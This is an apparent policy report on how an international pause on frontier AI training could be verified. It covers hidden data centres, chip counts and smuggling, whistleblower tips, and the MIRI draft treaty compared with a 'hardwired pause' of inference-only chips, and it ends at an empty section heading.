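These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. If 8-bit training used the same share of the chips' peak speed, every time in the table would be about half as long.

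Proposals for international agreements set very different limits on training compute. MIRI's draft treaty prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, while a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10^27.

With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a hidden site of 10,000 H100s would be a minor problem because it would need about eight years to reach the limit. Under MIRI's limit, even 1,000 H100s could exceed the threshold within a month, and a satellite search would probably miss a site that small. A stricter limit prohibits more of the dangerous training but requires the monitor to find much smaller sites. Even a limit of 10^27 could be broken in secret, since a hidden site of 100,000 H100s could reach it in less than a year.

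If a pause bans all training, a hidden site of any size could violate it. The monitor would have to specify the size of the smallest site its search could reliably find.

An operator could also spread one run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that combining several detection methods would make such an operation very unlikely to stay secret. Each additional site gives the monitor another chance to discover the operation. If the operator divided 10,000 H100s among ten sites, and the monitor had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding each site, its chance of finding at least one would be 89 per cent. That chance could be much lower if all ten sites used the same effective disguise.

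### Counting chips

Chip sales provide evidence that doesn't depend on what a building looks like. If a monitor knows how many chips exist, it can subtract those it has found to get the maximum number that could be hidden.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips untraced. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it would also be enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

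A small percentage error in the total can conceal many such sites. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. The mistake had added around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). This one bookkeeping error was about as large as the whole remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect. (It also suggests that their "20.2 million chips" are really H100-equivalents.)

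A monitor can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is or who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Its estimates rely mainly on revenue, which chip makers record when they deliver chips to their immediate customer. If that customer assembles servers, the chips may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later, and a monitor could mistake chips in transit for hidden ones.

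Concentrated ownership makes AI chips easier to count. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, so their inventories would cover most of the world's stock. Some treaty designs require a registry of chip serial numbers, which would mean a monitor did not need to estimate the number of chips from revenue.

Smuggling is a harder problem because smugglers want to keep chips out of the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The 90 per cent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

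Researchers used two kinds of evidence to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. Indictments and press investigations describe chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains, and reports from China's grey market describe chips being resold. A smuggled chip usually passes through both stages, so the two methods should give similar totals. The median estimate was about 530,000 chips based on diversion and 700,000 based on resale. The agreement is encouraging, although both estimates use some of the same reports.

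Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips would be enough for five hidden sites of 10,000 each. But subtraction doesn't show where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

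C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used public records to trace part of this trade. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS considers it almost certain that these findings understate the total.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

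People who know about a secret data centre can expose it even if it looks like an ordinary warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as methods monitors could use within a year.

These methods also work less well on small sites. If 500 people know about a hidden data centre and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the monitor has a 99 per cent chance of receiving at least one report. If only 30 people know, the chance is 26 per cent. A government could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff or by not telling most workers what the building is for.

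Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' records could also reveal a site whose chips were smuggled. They suggest checking declared data centres for hidden rooms that might contain an undeclared cluster.

Intercepted communications may be of limited use because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from outside networks. Vibration sensors could help confirm that machinery is running underground, but someone must first place them near the suspected site.

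### Grading a tip

A tip starts as an unverified claim, even if it comes from an intelligence agency. The monitor should record what the source personally saw, when they saw it and what they only heard from others. It should then look for evidence that the source could not have influenced. Two reports are not independent if they both go back to the same rumour.

Epoch AI's treatment of smuggling allegations is a useful model. Epoch gives an indictment more weight than a press report, reduces its totals to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and separately adds an estimate for undetected smuggling. It also warns that a newspaper's account of the grey market and a criminal indictment may describe some of the same servers.

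Suppose an anonymous engineer reports a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s in a small industrial building. The monitor believes from experience that 5 per cent of such tips are true. A satellite image then shows cooling towers on the roof. If 80 per cent of real sites of this kind have visible towers, but only 3 per cent of innocent buildings of that size do, the probability that the tip is true rises to about 58 per cent. That would justify an inspection but not a public accusation.

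If the image shows no towers, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. But this calculation assumes the operator hasn't disguised the cooling. If the engineer says the towers are hidden indoors, their absence from the image is almost no evidence against the tip.

Suppose an engineer tells the monitor that a building holds an undeclared cluster of AI chips. If inspectors enter and find the chips, the monitor can report the cluster as confirmed, but it still needs logs, saved weights or other evidence to show that the cluster trained a model. If guards refuse entry, the tip remains unverified. An empty building doesn't prove that the engineer lied, because the operator may have moved the chips before the inspection. The monitor should therefore check for recent deliveries and unused electrical equipment before it closes the case.

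### Data centres under the sea

An underwater data centre would have no cooling towers for a satellite to see. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a state could in principle secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only if it were willing to accept high costs and long delays.

Power and cooling would be manageable. A site of this size would need about 150 to 200 MW, and existing submarine cables carry far more. Maintenance is the main obstacle. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians can't enter a sealed capsule on the seabed to replace a faulty cable, so the operator would need to install many spare parts in advance or find a way to make difficult repairs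 underwater.

An underwater data centre would be hard to find once it was running. The sea would usually disperse its heat before it produced a clear signal at the surface. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its electrical equipment from several kilometres away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

Building an underwater data centre would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables such a site would need. Most carry transponders that report their position. The monitor can use satellites to look for ships that have switched theirs off, and to watch the limited number of shipyards able to build the capsules. Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site less likely than one underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where staff can repair the equipment and deliveries attract less attention.

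A monitor that began work on the first day of a pause would have missed the construction of any site already finished. It could recover some of that evidence from satellite archives, since older commercial images are easier to obtain than new ones. A pause agreement should therefore let the monitor search shipping records, building permits and supplier contracts from several years before the pause.

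## Two treaty designs for a negotiated pause

A monitor can search suppliers' records or enter a suspected building only if governments have agreed to let it. Researchers have published two designs for a US-China agreement that would grant such powers, and they differ in what the monitor would watch. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues, would let AI chips keep running while monitors check how their owners use them. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed the other design, the "hardwired pause", in an October 2026 working paper. Under their plan, every AI chip that factories make would be able to run existing models but couldn't practically train new ones.

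### Training limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits compute:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as much.
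- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers have to report a run in advance and give monitors supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and they check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could stop them from making large changes. The draft counts any training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, so a company could not escape the 10^23 FLOP limit by calling the work pre-training.

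The draft doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same weights count as a single run. A developer who split a banned run into parts would still need the inspectors' approval for each part above 10^22 FLOP, but not for smaller parts.

### Registering and moving the chips

The draft's rules on chip locations cover any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state has 120 days to bring these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of locations, chip types, serial numbers and network connections. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

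Anyone who wanted to move registered chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspectorate. Broken chips would count as working until the inspectorate certified their destruction, so an owner could not keep a working chip out of the count by reporting it as scrap. Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

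An appendix gives a slower timetable that starts with the largest clusters. The times below assume 8-bit training at half of peak speed, so they are shorter than the earlier estimates for hidden sites.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Monitors register it by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
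| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For size thresholds of 10,000 chips and below, each registration deadline falls at about the time a cluster of exactly that size could finish a banned run. Clusters between two thresholds have more time to cheat before the deadline. For example, one with 9,000 H100s could stay unregistered until day 10 but would need only about 31 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The limit for old models leaves another gap. At the same speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so anyone could break the post-training ban with a cluster too small to require registration.

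The appendix also conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the main text, since it allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. On day 120, a monitor could confirm that a state had submitted its register, but not yet that the register included every cluster of that size.

### Inspections and reports

At declared sites, the inspectorate could combine resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared workloads. It could also require slower cables between chips. At military and other sensitive sites, foreign inspectors could have less physical access, with more automated checks.

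For suspected sites, the draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would work as follows:

1. A state presents credible information about a violation to the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China.
2. The council approves the inspection by consensus.
3. The state where the site is located has 24 hours to open it. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.
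4. A team that both the inspected state and the requesting state have accepted goes in.

Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block any inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep using their own intelligence agencies as well, but an agency that suspects a violation can't force an inspection.

The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If 5 per cent of tips are true, as in the earlier example, 20 inspections based on tips alone would find one real site on average. If monitors first used satellite images to screen the tips and raise the share of true ones to 58 per cent, 20 inspections would find about 12 real sites.

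A state that receives a formal complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The inspectorate passes everything it learns to the United States and China. The draft has no general requirement to publish inspection results, so other governments and rival companies might see much less.

### Switching off hardware that monitors can't check

If the inspectorate decides that its methods can't give enough assurance about some hardware, the owner has to power it off. The inspectorate then checks continually that the hardware stays off, using inspectors or another method it approves.

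The rule settles in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In Iran, the IAEA could report only that it was unable to rule out diversion, and it still had no access to the uranium. Under the draft, the chips must be shut down if a monitor can't tell training from inference, even if the monitor hasn't proved a violation. Inspectors can then confirm the shutdown by disconnecting and sealing the power supply, counting the servers and metering any electricity still entering the building.

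Peter Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, describes a shutdown as a last resort in *The Closing Window* (2026) because it also ends the income from customers.

A strict inspectorate might need a shutdown from the first week. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports no known prototype that could check inference tightly enough to slow training substantially. Scher and colleagues expect that chips will need either continuous on-site inspection or a shutdown until remote monitoring matures. An inspectorate that wanted to avoid disrupting customers would be tempted to call weak methods sufficient.

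The two leading states could also escape the rule, because each member of the Executive Council can veto the inspectorate's decisions, including an order to switch off that member's own clusters. A stronger draft would remove the veto for power-off orders.

### How a chip could be unfit for training

Under the hardwired pause, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI, such as Nvidia's, and make inference-only chips instead. The pause might last ten years. Statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday, two of the Berkeley researchers behind the proposal, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

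Unlike training, inference doesn't need the backward pass or the step that updates the weights. According to Holliday, an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs and specialise in those that inference uses. Designers could also make the chip run only approved models.

The most restrictive version builds one model's weights into the circuits, so the chip cannot change them. The start-up Taalas was demonstrating such a chip in early 2026, according to Turing Post. These chips have had limited appeal because developers replace their models often. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue that a pause would make the chips more attractive because models would stay current for longer.

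*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that owners could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, and gives Amazon's Inferentia as an example. To prevent this, future chips would have to be deliberately designed to perform badly at training, which the paper estimated in 2025 would take one to four years.

In reinforcement learning, generating outputs can take most of the compute, so it matters a great deal whether a chip accepts new weights. An evader could load each new version of a model onto lawful inference chips, generate the outputs there, and update the weights on a much smaller hidden cluster. Chips with built-in weights would prevent this, but chips that merely lack the backward pass would do so only if their lock on approved models held.

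### Retiring the old chips

Stopping production does nothing about the training-capable chips already in data centres. States would have to find and register the vast majority of them and prevent their use for training until the replacements arrived. Fithian expects business records to help, because companies that buy expensive computers usually declare them to tax authorities to deduct the cost.

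Owners would then phase out the old chips as production of new ones grew. Some of the old chips could go to "scientific preserves", internationally governed facilities where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work.

Until the old chips are gone, the hardwired pause would need the same inspections as the MIRI draft. Afterwards, monitors at ordinary data centres would check that the chips in the racks were of an approved type, instead of having to identify each job, compare patterns of power use or re-run samples of customers' requests. Inspectors could test each chip design once, by trying to train on it, and then compare random samples from the factory and the racks with the approved design.

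More of the inspection would move to the factories. Scher and colleagues point out that monitors there can tell AI chips from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. An inference-only chip might share both features with a training chip, so inspectors would also need access to the design, which is a valuable secret.

### Who has to do what

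| | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| States | Enforce the training limits, find and register clusters, admit inspectors, restrict AI research, protect whistleblowers | Stop production and sale of training-capable chips, take a census of old ones, oversee their retirement, govern the preserves |
| AI companies and data-centre owners | Declare clusters and workloads, seek approval for medium-sized runs, switch chips off when told to | Register old chips, keep them from training, replace them with approved ones |
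| Chip makers | Let monitors track every AI chip to a declared site, or stop production | Stop making training-capable chips, develop inference-only ones, accept strict monitoring of factories |

The MIRI draft binds only states, which would have to pass laws to impose these duties on companies. A monitor that found an unregistered cluster would report the state's failure to enforce the rules, even if the government did not know about it.

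### What a monitor could certify, and when

The table assumes that the monitor can enter some declared sites and factories but not all of them.

| Period | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Confirmed: chip counts at the large sites it has entered, and any clusters it has seen switched off. Unverified: the size and use of all other clusters | Confirmed: production of training-capable chips has stopped at the factories it has entered. Unverified: output elsewhere, and the use of old chips it doesn't monitor |
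| First year | Confirmed: registers match the racks at inspected sites. Deduction: no run above 10^24 FLOP there, if its methods can detect one. Unknown: clusters nobody has declared or found | Confirmed: what the inspected factories make, and test results for any new chips. Deduction: a maximum number of missing old chips, if sales records are complete |
| Later | The same statements, as long as inspections continue | Confirmed: destruction of the old chips it has counted. Deduction: inspected sites can't train a frontier model, if the new chips work as designed. Unknown: old chips nobody registered |

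In the first month, a monitor can report more about training under the MIRI draft, because inspectors begin with the largest clusters. A halt in chip production does not show what existing chips are doing.

After several years, the hardwired pause would give more durable evidence. Suppose inspectors lost access for 17 months, as they did at Iran's bombed enrichment sites. Under the MIRI draft, a company could use its chips for training as soon as the inspectors left. A company whose chips could only run inference would first have to obtain other hardware or find a way round the design.

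Hidden old chips would remain the main uncertainty. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and the census missed 1 per cent, 200,000 would be unaccounted for. That could be enough for a training run of Astra's size, depending on how fast Astra's chips were. The missing chips would be less dangerous if they were scattered among hundreds of owners.

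### Falling compute needs

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability each year. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that it falls threefold annually, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. If a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP today, developers could train it with less than 10^24 FLOP after about four years at the slowest of these rates, or in less than 14 months at the fastest. After ten years at the slowest rate, 16 H100s could train it in little more than a day.

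The MIRI draft addresses this by restricting research. The restrictions cover work on better general training methods, training spread over many sites, and more efficient AI chips, but not medical and other specialised applications. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. The head of the inspectorate could also lower the compute limits immediately, for up to 30 days, while the Executive Council decided whether to keep the change.

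Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would be necessary for any pause longer than a few months. But controls on people may not be enough if AI does the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of substantially advancing superintelligence through inference alone. METR's later finding that AI had probably driven most of the acceleration at Anthropic makes that assumption much less safe. Both designs let companies keep running their models, so monitors might need to check what the models are working on.

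Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide. They say a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast efficiency improves. Their plan could therefore sustain a ten-year pause under favourable conditions, but this seems very unlikely at the faster rates of improvement without limits on research.

A growing stock of chips adds to the problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing during a pause that both sides observe, a secret effort that starts later can overtake the frozen frontier in less time. The hardwired pause has an advantage because it stops the supply of new training-capable chips. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production but doesn't require it to.

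### Chips with lawful uses

Anthropic has called for an option to pause, but it acknowledges that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). A monitor who sees a chip in a data centre therefore learns very little about its owner's intentions.

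Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which monitors can find and watch. Fithian similarly argues that a company would have to divert more than 100,000 chips from their declared work for months. The argument is convincing for a run as large as Astra's, but much weaker for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which needs far fewer chips. The hardwired pause deals with dual use more directly, but only after the old chips are gone.

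### States outside the agreement

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop determined states. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The article credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge those failures and propose stronger pressure. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, which would also give countries a reason to join. If a state still pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member wanting to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters. North Korea left the nuclear treaty and accepted years of sanctions, so a determined government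 might ignore those terms too.

These threats could make verification harder because, as in Iran, a government that fears an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out.

The paper on the hardwired pause covers only a plan in which the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can check the other. Fithian told Nautilus that suppliers could slow a superpower that refused, because even China still depends on foreign components for its chips, but that imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing to one. Under either design, a monitor's statement should name the states it doesn't cover, because even a perfect record among members is no evidence about other states.

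### The cost to lawful users

Investors expect a pause to hurt chip makers. On 14 September 2026, after Amodei and other executives called for slower development, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, AMD's 4 per cent and Intel's 6 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown in growth, because companies could keep serving customers with current models.

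The MIRI draft depends on that distinction. Customers would keep existing services, and the inspectorate could permit larger runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Governments could pay owners to move their chips or subsidise their electricity. Even with these measures, Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that people would miss some benefits of better AI. Customers would lose far more if the inspectorate often had to switch chips off.

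The hardwired pause distributes its burdens differently. Chip makers would lose their most profitable designs, and scientists who train their own models would depend on access to the preserves. Customers could benefit from faster inference, but they would have fewer companies to choose from because no newcomer could train a rival frontier model. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that the existing developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them.

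## Inspectors from rival states inside AI laboratories

A long pause would probably need limits on AI research as well as on chips, as MIRI recognises in its draft. To check that those limits are followed, a monitor has to know what people and AI models are working on. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies.

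Inspectors would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, examine hardware and question employees. They could read the company's messages, code, work logs and compute records but not change them. Companies already keep most of these records, and Choussat and Khoja write that most companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents could search this material and pass anything suspicious to a human inspector. Inspectors would see much more than the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have invited.

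### Limits on post-training and automated research

Suppose an agreement lets companies run their existing models but forbids them to use those models to invent better training methods. A chip does the same kind of computation whether the model is answering a customer or writing a new training algorithm, so a power meter can't distinguish the two. Re-running the job would confirm only that the declared model produced the output, so a person or a program has to read the output to detect a violation.

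Choussat and Khoja would have inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they support research on more capable AI. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work on their own, track how much compute the company uses to run models internally, and make sure no AI starts a training run. To enforce limits on post-training, they would measure a model's abilities before and after, and check which skills the training data covers. An agreement could then allow training for medicine or safety, for example, but forbid it for general computer use.

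Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions. For companies that have declared themselves to the monitor, he considers automated review of code and model outputs the most promising. The reviewing program might report only that a file contains a new training algorithm, without showing the file to anyone. Inspectors would still have to establish that the program had received all the code and that nobody had manipulated its results. Companies would accept requests for selected records more readily than resident auditors, but the records would provide weaker evidence.

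Small experiments are the main gap. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s fit in one server and would finish that much computation in under four days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want a big cluster. A monitor that watches the biggest clusters can review the training code there for methods unknown before the pause. This would stop the group from using monitored chips, but not a secret data centre. The risk grows as AI takes over more of the research, because a hidden project would then need few human experts who might reveal it.

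### Why states refuse inspectors

The argument against letting a rival's inspectors in has four steps:

1. A state won't limit its own AI development unless it can check its rival, and for many limits it can do so only from inside.
2. Inspectors inside a laboratory also learn things that have nothing to do with compliance, such as how to copy its methods or sabotage its computers.
3. The inspected state therefore refuses access or narrows it.
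4. Narrow access leaves the other state in doubt, so it won't commit itself.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of this problem. One state can arm in secret while the other monitors it. In each period, a secret project succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay as long as

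[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the maximum value to the state of keeping the deal, G is how much better off the state would be after a successful project than after punishment, and k is the project's cost. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the deal ends if the project succeeds or the monitor detects the project first.

Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. The monitor then needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detection in each period if G is 50, and at least 67 per cent if G is 80. A government that expects advanced AI to bring a decisive advantage will therefore demand much closer inspection of its rival.

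The model also implies an upper limit on access. Beyond some level, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal, so the other state won't allow that much access. If access at this limit gives a 50 per cent chance of detection, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second.

If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. The dispute over whole-lab inspection is therefore about the second step and how much harm the inspectors' extra knowledge could do.

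The fourth step has a historical counterexample. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections of their own plants either. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides reached a treaty after narrowing the inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some violations could go undetected.

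Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspections are a good precedent for admitting a rival's inspectors, but a much weaker one for letting them read a company's messages and code.

### Separating compliance from secrets

Daley (2026) uses the term "filterability" for the property that the missile sensor had, in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks. An inspection method is filterable if the monitor can learn whether the other side is complying without learning its secrets, and if the inspected side can check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see doesn't meet this standard.

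Inspecting a whole lab almost inevitably reveals its secrets to a rival, since inspectors can't forget the messages they have read. Engineers are trying to build narrower checks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes tools that test single claims, such as that a set of chips runs only inference, while the owner withholds its weights and data. Re-running jobs in a sealed facility is also meant to check claims without revealing this information to inspectors.

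Limits on research are harder for inspectors to check because the evidence of a violation may be the very information a laboratory wants to keep secret. Nobody can tell whether a training method is new without examining it. A program that reviewed the method and output only yes or no would help, but both governments would have to trust it.

Daley warns that even narrow reports, taken together, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. He adds that a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI. He recommends that a technical body measure what information leaks when the monitor asks many questions and combines the answers with other data. He acknowledges that whether any such system would withstand a hostile state is still conjecture.

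Daley also thinks the four steps reinforce one another. When a government that fears spying releases less data, opponents of the agreement in the rival state cite the remaining doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. To slow this cycle, he wants experts to test possible ways of cheating against assumptions that both sides have agreed on beforehand. The start-up Lucid Computing does similar testing on a small scale, according to Amodo. It has a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the failures too. However, tests run by one side won't necessarily convince the other.

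### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. It asked for seven visits a year. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three and considered any more to be spying.

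The United States had been lowering the number of inspections it demanded. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, wrote that it had come down from between 12 and 20 to between 8 and 10. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered between two and four. Dean denied it, but no interpreter had been present, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* described the request for seven as a tacit admission that a treaty needed very few inspections.

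Suppose the seismometers left ten unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 30 per cent chance of finding the test and seven would have a 70 per cent chance. With 40 unexplained tremors, the chances would be 7.5 and 17.5 per cent. Better seismometers could reduce the number of tremors to investigate, but each government would still have to decide what chance of detection was high enough. Daley therefore regards both figures, three visits and seven, as political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. Members of Kennedy's administration disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed.

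Compromising on five inspections might not have saved the ban. Khrushchev had written in January that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering it only for the sake of agreement. On 15 July he withdrew the offer, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Three weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty without inspections that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

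A pause on AI could end in a similar compromise. Governments might ban the largest training runs, which they have some chance of detecting from outside, but still allow small experiments and automated research because only inspectors could check them. Such an agreement would be easier to sign, but it would not cover the research that makes a compute limit obsolete.

### Do secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja reply that whole-lab inspection would reveal little that a rival can't already learn. Employees move between companies, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems. A state can also bribe or coerce staff, or hack the company.

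This reply is serious because it attacks the step on which the argument depends. But stolen information is often incomplete and out of date, whereas an inspector could read the latest code and ask the engineers to explain it. President Trump says the United States leads China by at least a year. If he is right, leaks have not yet made the two countries equal, although American access to better chips might explain part of the lead. The leading country would also give up more than it received.

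The reply is even weaker for secrets that would help an attacker. Inspectors would learn which machines matter most, how the company protects them and which employees might be open to recruitment. Choussat and Khoja themselves suggest that a state refused access could respond by poisoning its rival's training data or attacking the rival's chips. A state would be much better at both if its inspectors had spent months inside the laboratory.

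### Refusal at a classified military site

Choussat and Khoja expect that a country that refuses inspection would struggle to hide its projects, since its rival could still check chip sales, satellite images and electricity records. The rival could also treat the refusal itself as evidence of cheating, though the strength of that evidence depends on how often innocent sites refuse.

Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a site is running forbidden training, and that a guilty site would refuse entry 95 per cent of the time.

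| Type of site | Chance that an innocent site refuses | Chance of forbidden training after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial laboratory under an agreement to admit inspectors | 10% | 51% |
| Classified military site | 90% | 10.5% |

If the commercial laboratory refused to admit inspectors, that would justify an urgent investigation. A refusal at the military site would be almost no evidence of training, because commanders would keep foreign inspectors away from weapons plans or intelligence work whether or not anyone was training a model.

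Iraq shows how a government can misread another's refusal to cooperate with inspectors. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his own safety. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

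A treaty could forbid states to refuse inspections, but governments may hesitate to demand them. The MIRI draft borrows the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which members have no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded such an inspection. For military sites, a pause agreement might instead limit the number of AI chips and have monitors count deliveries at the gate.

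### Where Washington and Beijing stand

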